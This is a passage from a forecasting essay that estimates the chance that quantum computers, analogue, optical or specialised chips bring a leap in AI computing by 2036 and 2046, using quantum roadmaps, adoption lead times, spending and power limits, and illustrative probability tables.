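IBM's record shows why counting physical qubits is misleading. IBM delivered the 1,121-qubit chip on time in 2023, but then built its main machines around chips with 133 to 156 qubits because they made fewer errors. Dropping the 4,158-qubit target was probably sensible engineering, but forecasts based on that target would have been wrong.

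Honeywell's target, quantum volume, was better than qubit count because it combines the number of qubits with their accuracy. But it doesn't include speed, and a machine can reach a very high score without running any useful program. Quantinuum also delivered Helios in 2025, as planned, with 98 qubits. This record makes its 2029 date for Apollo more credible than most, but Apollo requires a much larger step than Helios did.

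### What outsiders expect

The largest independent assessment is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative at DARPA, the US defence research agency. It examines whether any company's design could lead by 2033 to a machine whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Jacobs reports in *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* that the programme's manager, Joe Altepeter, said in December 2025 that success by at least one company was "more likely than not", a conclusion he had not expected to reach so soon. After six months, his evaluators had found "huge obstacles" for every design but none that ruled out success. That is encouraging from a programme set up to test companies' claims, but it tests only whether a machine would be useful to industry at all, so a machine that passed could still be useless for training a language model.

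Quantum computers have been improving more slowly than the companies' plans require. Proctor and colleagues estimate that the longest program a machine can run has doubled every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, the machines would be able to run programs long enough for useful problems between 2050 and 2070. To get there by the early 2030s, progress would have to be about four times as fast.

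Error correction could make quantum hardware improve suddenly. Craig Gidney, a quantum-computing researcher at Google, describes how the lifetime of a bit protected by a simple code took almost a decade to approach one second, then reached hours a year later. In his model, each additional qubit doubles the lifetime, and the number of qubits doubles every year. Going from 8 to 16 qubits multiplies the lifetime by 256, and going from 16 to 32 multiplies it by another 65,536. The simple code corrects only one kind of error. A surface code corrects both kinds, but its distance, which determines how strongly it suppresses errors, grows only with the square root of the number of qubits. The jump would therefore be less sudden, though logical error rates should still fall unevenly. The model gives no reason to expect a similar jump in gate speed, which matters more for AI.

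Dan Olds was more sceptical in The Register after the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026. According to El Balad, he wrote that quantum computers are at least five years from doing work that supercomputers cannot do better. He estimates that basic scientific modelling needs 100 to 500 logical qubits, each made from 500 to 2,000 physical ones. The middle value of 300 logical qubits would therefore take 150,000 to 600,000 physical qubits. A Chinese article that makes the same argument, CBINEWS's *量子计算离实用还有多远？* (2026), gives an upper figure of several million, which is more than these numbers imply. It adds that current machines use at most a few dozen logical qubits for anything that resembles an algorithm.

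Olds relies partly on an unnamed contact, and his range for physical qubits assumes surface codes, which IBM and Quantinuum both hope to improve on. His five-year estimate is still only about two years later than the companies' 2029 target. Olds and the companies disagree much more about whether the newer codes will work at scale than about how many logical qubits a useful machine needs.

*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) is one of the few long-range forecasts old enough to check. Sevilla and Riedel extended the trends in qubit numbers and error rates, and gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate basic fault-tolerant computation before 2026. They also gave less than a 5% chance that a machine would be able to break 2,048-bit RSA before 2039.

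The first forecast has held up by its own strict measure. Under that measure, a logical qubit must be reliable enough to run very long programs, which takes about 4,000 physical qubits when one gate in 1,000 fails. A 156-qubit chip like IBM's therefore has about 0.04 logical qubits. Under a looser definition, Google arguably came close in 2024, when the logical error rate of its Willow chip fell as the error-correcting code grew, but that experiment only tested memory.

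The second forecast now looks less certain, because better algorithms have reduced the demands on the machine. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million physical qubits, and by 2025 Gidney had brought this estimate below one million. His method needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates. If IBM delivers Blue Jay in 2033, it would have enough logical qubits, but it might not be able to run enough gates. By Proctor and colleagues' conversion, those Toffoli gates amount to about 2.8 billion T gates, nearly three times Blue Jay's planned limit if IBM counts T gates.

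## How to turn the evidence into a forecast for 2036 and 2046

A new type of chip or quantum computer can work in a laboratory for years before it does much of the world's AI computing. A forecast for a given year therefore has to allow time for factories to make it, programmers to learn to use it and companies to buy it.

### From a working device to a large share of AI computing

GPUs spread quickly, within six to ten years of CUDA's launch. Google's TPUs took about as long to spread, even though Google was a guaranteed customer. Google began using them in 2015, and Epoch AI's sales data imply that they made up about 13% of the AI computing power sold in the first nine months of 2024. Their share was probably about a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, assuming that total sales grew 2.5-fold a year from the equivalent of four million H100s in the last quarter of 2025.

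Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest details of a chip with very short-wavelength light, took longer because suppliers had to develop new light sources, mirrors and materials for it. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first full-size test machines in 2006, and mass production began around 2019. The H100, from 2022, was Nvidia's first flagship AI chip made this way. By the last quarter of 2023, it accounted for 86% of spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's figures.

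IBM worked on a superconducting computer from the 1960s but never completed it. The company ended the main project in 1983, when its memory chips were late and silicon was catching up.

| Technology | Working device | Large share of AI computing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs with CUDA | 2006 | between 2012 and 2016 | 6 to 10 |
| Google's TPU | 2015 | between 2024 and 2026 | 9 to 11 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 2006 | 2023 | 17 |
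| IBM's superconducting computer | laboratory circuits only | never | none |

If the lead time is ten years, a technology must already exist as a device that can do useful AI work to matter by 2036. One that needs new manufacturing methods has until about 2029 to be ready for 2046. The table can help estimate how long success takes, but not how likely it is, because it covers only four cases and most new devices fail.

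### What slows adoption

Most developers write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that engineers have tuned for one type of chip. Nvidia has been building its kernels and tools since 2006, and a newcomer has to write its own. Developers may also have to retrain their models to tolerate the noise in an analogue chip.

This barrier is lower for the largest buyers, who can afford to rewrite their software. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic agreed to take at least a million TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a new chip could spread widely even if only a few customers adopted it.

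Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates of the time between a decision to expand and the result:

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 |

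A start-up that uses an existing factory avoids the longest wait, but it has to compete with Nvidia for space there. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips and does most of the packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory. Epoch AI puts this packaging capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. At the midpoints of its estimates, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026.

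Even though companies already own many older chips, a new type of chip that won all sales would account for most of the computing power ever sold within two years. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, the last two years of sales make up 84% of the total ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²). If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, at 49% a year, the share would still be 55%.

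Nvidia's upgrade to Blackwell shows how fast adoption can be when a new chip runs existing CUDA software and its supplier has already booked factory space. Blackwell chips took 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 60% two quarters later.

### Money, electricity and memory

If spending stayed flat, keeping up today's fivefold yearly growth in training compute for ten years would require chips almost ten million times better per dollar (5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million). The present trend would provide a factor of 54, and a leap to ten times that trend would provide 540. Training compute could then grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year. The extra tenfold gain is equivalent to about 17 months of growth at the current pace.

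Spending has made up the difference so far. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US output. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a few more years by increasing their share. After that, if price-performance keeps improving at its present rate, quadrupling their computing power every year would require total spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of US output.

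Longer training runs will also stop adding to compute growth. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that would probably not be worth it, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth becomes about 3.6-fold.

Electricity is the next limit. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the total would be about 20 gigawatts. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt, but Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Chips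 that were ten times as energy-efficient could do the work of a 10-gigawatt site with one gigawatt.

Memory was already scarce in 2025, when the market for the fast memory in AI chips grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. Computing power as a whole became scarcer in 2026, and You reports that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of the year. A chip that holds a model's weights in its own circuits would need less external memory but more silicon, so factory capacity could become the scarce resource instead.

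These limits make a leap more valuable, and companies will probably spend more looking for one. They also favour technologies that existing factories can produce in large numbers, because a better chip available only in thousands would hardly change total AI compute.

### The procedure

The calculation starts with a fixed threshold. Relative to 2026, a leap needs price-performance 540 times higher by 2036 or 29,000 times higher by 2046. In energy efficiency, the thresholds are about 290 and 8,400 times. For each route, the forecaster then estimates four probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

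1. **It works.** A complete machine runs a competitive AI model, or does other valuable AI work, outside the laboratory.
2. **It applies to most AI work.** A chip that can only run small models fails here.
3. **Companies adopt it in time.** It provides at least a quarter of new AI computing power by the target year.
4. **The gain is large enough.** The forecaster writes down a range for the gain on the whole job, including memory, cooling and conversion, and estimates how much of the range lies above the threshold.

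Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that this route produces a leap. The routes are not independent, because a shortage of investment would hurt all of them and a new material could help several. But the chance that at least one succeeds is always at least the chance of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' chances.

### A worked example for 2036

Suppose analogue in-memory chips have a 40% chance of working, since today's largest hold tens of millions of weights and a competitive language model needs billions. Suppose also a 40% chance that they apply to most AI work, because they can run models but are badly suited to training them, and a 25% chance that they are adopted, given the ten-year lead time. The best analogue grids are at most three times as efficient as a whole Rubin site, so they need to improve almost another hundredfold to reach the threshold,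 and a 10% chance of that is generous. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.4%.

The other rows come from the same kind of judgement. All the inputs are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

| Route | Works | Applies | Adopted | Large enough | Chance of a leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised digital chips | 90% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Analogue in-memory chips | 40% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |
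| Optical calculation | 30% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Superconducting, reversible and other chips | 20% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Quantum computers | 70% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 0.02% |

The combined chance is between 0.9% and 1.8%. Specialised digital chips contribute most because they already exist, but they face the same physical limits as GPUs. Quantum computers have a high estimate in the first column and a near-zero one in the second, because no known algorithm speeds up the main work of training or running a large model enough. The quantum estimate would stay tiny even if every company delivered its planned machine on time.

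### A worked example for 2046

The extra ten years from 2036 to 2046 help most with adoption. They also raise the threshold, which hurts digital chips in particular because they would need 8,400 times today's energy efficiency, and the estimated room for improvement is only about 200 times.

| Route | Works | Applies | Adopted | Large enough | Chance of a leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised digital chips | 95% | 60% | 80% | 2% | 0.9% |
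| Analogue in-memory chips | 60% | 50% | 60% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Optical calculation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Superconducting, reversible and other chips | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 1.9% |
| Quantum computers | 90% | 2% | 40% | 50% | 0.4% |

The combined chance is between 2.7% and 7.8%. It would be 7.5% if the routes were fully independent, so how the routes are combined matters less than the inputs.

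The forecast depends most on the size of the gain. For analogue chips in 2046, the chance that the gain is large enough could be as low as 3% or as high as 50%, which moves the result from 0.5% to 9%. A reasonable person could put the chance that the chips work anywhere from 40% to 80%, but that moves the result only from 1.8% to 3.6%. The quantum forecast depends most on the chance that quantum computers apply to most AI work. A new training algorithm that raised that chance from 2% to 10% would raise the quantum forecast from 0.4% to 1.8%.

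The wording of the question matters almost as much. Suppose ordinary chips keep improving 49% a year until 2036, then slow to 20% as they near their limits. By 2046 they would be about 330 times better than today's. A new technology ten times better than that would look like a leap at the time, but it would reach only 3,300 times today's level, far short of 29,000. If the question is about a tenfold lead over the ordinary chips of 2046, the chances in the "large enough" column might rise to 10% for digital chips, 40% for analogue and optical ones and 50% for the rest. The routes would then sum to 20% instead of 8%.

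Multiplying several guesses also tends to give a figure that looks more precise than it is. The tables leave out technologies that nobody has proposed yet, and the limits on existing ones could be wrong. Allowing a few percentage points for such errors gives a chance of a leap of about 5% for 2036 and 15% for 2046 under the fixed thresholds. The allowance is a judgement, and it makes up about half or more of each final figure. In both years, smaller gains, such as a threefold saving on running models, are much more likely than a leap.

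### Published projections and how they have fared

The best-known projection of AI computing stops at 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, 2024) examined electricity, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on speed caused by unavoidable delays within each training step. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, using about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. According to The Decoder, the paper found that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits, with enough power for a run of 1 to 5 gigawatts at one site or 2 to 45 gigawatts spread over several.

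The projection assumed fourfold growth a year, and the current estimate is fivefold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion. Neither projection relies on a new kind of hardware, which is some evidence that AI compute can keep growing quickly for several years without a leap. They are of little use for forecasting the 2030s, when spending can no longer grow as fast.

Epoch AI's article on lead times was more pessimistic, estimating that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of delay. That would move a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. There is no sign of this slowdown in spending so far. The article put the yearly growth of OpenAI's computing stock at 2.2 times, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that, as of November 2026, spending on computing was growing three times a year at OpenAI and four times at Anthropic. The estimate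 could still prove right, because the longest delays come at a scale that no company has reached.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" looked much further ahead. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the computing that AI developers could afford with estimates of what human-level AI might need, based partly on the human brain. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, a gain of 32% a year. That is close to You's historical rate of 30% a year for AI chips and below the 49% measured since 2023. Scott Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that her assumptions about spending and price-performance were fairly accurate.

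A small error in a yearly growth rate can compound into a difference as large as a leap. Over six years, growth of 32% a year gives a factor of 5 and 49% gives 11. Over 20 years, the factors are about 260 and 2,900, the second more than ten times the first.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating progress in algorithms. In the terms Alexander uses, she expected about 30% a year, and the actual rate has been about 200%, which means the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of three each year. She based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on this input. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. At the actual rate, better algorithms are equivalent to a tenfold hardware leap about every two years.

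Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of GPU progress, criticised the model for using single values for inputs that should have been ranges. The same criticism applies to the tables above. Better evidence on the whole-system gain of analogue and optical chips would change the result most, so forecasters should spend most of their time on that.

The Global Risk Institute in Canada regularly asks quantum experts how soon a quantum computer will be able to break RSA encryption. Their answers help with estimates in the "works" column but not the "applies" column. Breaking RSA requires factoring a large number, a task with a tiny input, a short answer and a far larger quantum speedup than any known method offers for training neural networks.

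### Whether AI could speed up hardware research

AI systems already help to design chips, tune quantum computers and find their errors. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini models by 23%. Total training time fell by only 1% because the kernel accounted for a small part of it, which is another case of Amdahl's law.

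Speeding up chip design has a limited effect because factories take years to build. If designing and testing a chip takes 18 months and building a factory for it takes four and a half years, an AI system that designed and tested the chip instantly would cut the total from six years to four and a half. Manufacturing and packaging each batch also takes a few months. Epoch AI's article on lead times suggests that robots and AI planning could shorten construction, but calls this very speculative.

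Quantum algorithms are different because researchers can discover one without building anything. If an AI system found a fast quantum method for training, that would remove the main obstacle in the "applies" column, although the quantum computer would still need to be large and cheap enough. Proven limits, such as the one on Grover's algorithm, would still hold.

AI-assisted research would also improve ordinary GPUs, so a new technology would face a stronger rival. Because such research could help every route at once, the forecaster should treat it as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI greatly speeds up hardware research, and that the chance of a leap by 2046 is 23% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 23% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 8%. This matches the sum in the table for 2046, so a forecaster who already allowed for this scenario when filling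 in the table should not add it again.

### Common errors

A forecaster should measure the trend in price-performance over at least two generations of chips, because it improves in spurts. The chips that companies bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024, mainly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. Ten years at that rate would bring a 650-fold gain, enough to count as a leap by 2036, but the rate had been only 6% a year until mid-2024.

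**Multiplying gains that overlap overstates the total.** Suppose one new chip cuts the energy of arithmetic tenfold by using analogue circuits, and another cuts it fivefold by using shorter numbers and a lower voltage. Multiplying these gives a fiftyfold gain, but the analogue circuit replaces the digital one that the second method improves, and its own gain may already come partly from shorter numbers. Even the full fiftyfold gain would make the whole machine only 1.6 times more efficient if arithmetic originally used 40% of the energy.

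**Treating a company's target date as a forecast.** Broadcom and two investment firms plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion covers one gigawatt. At the same price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, most of which the partners have yet to raise. A target is better evidence when the company has a record to check it against. In the earlier table, companies met two of seven quantum hardware targets on time. Seven cases picked for their prominence cannot give an exact success rate, but they are a better starting point than assuming that a company will meet its next target on time.
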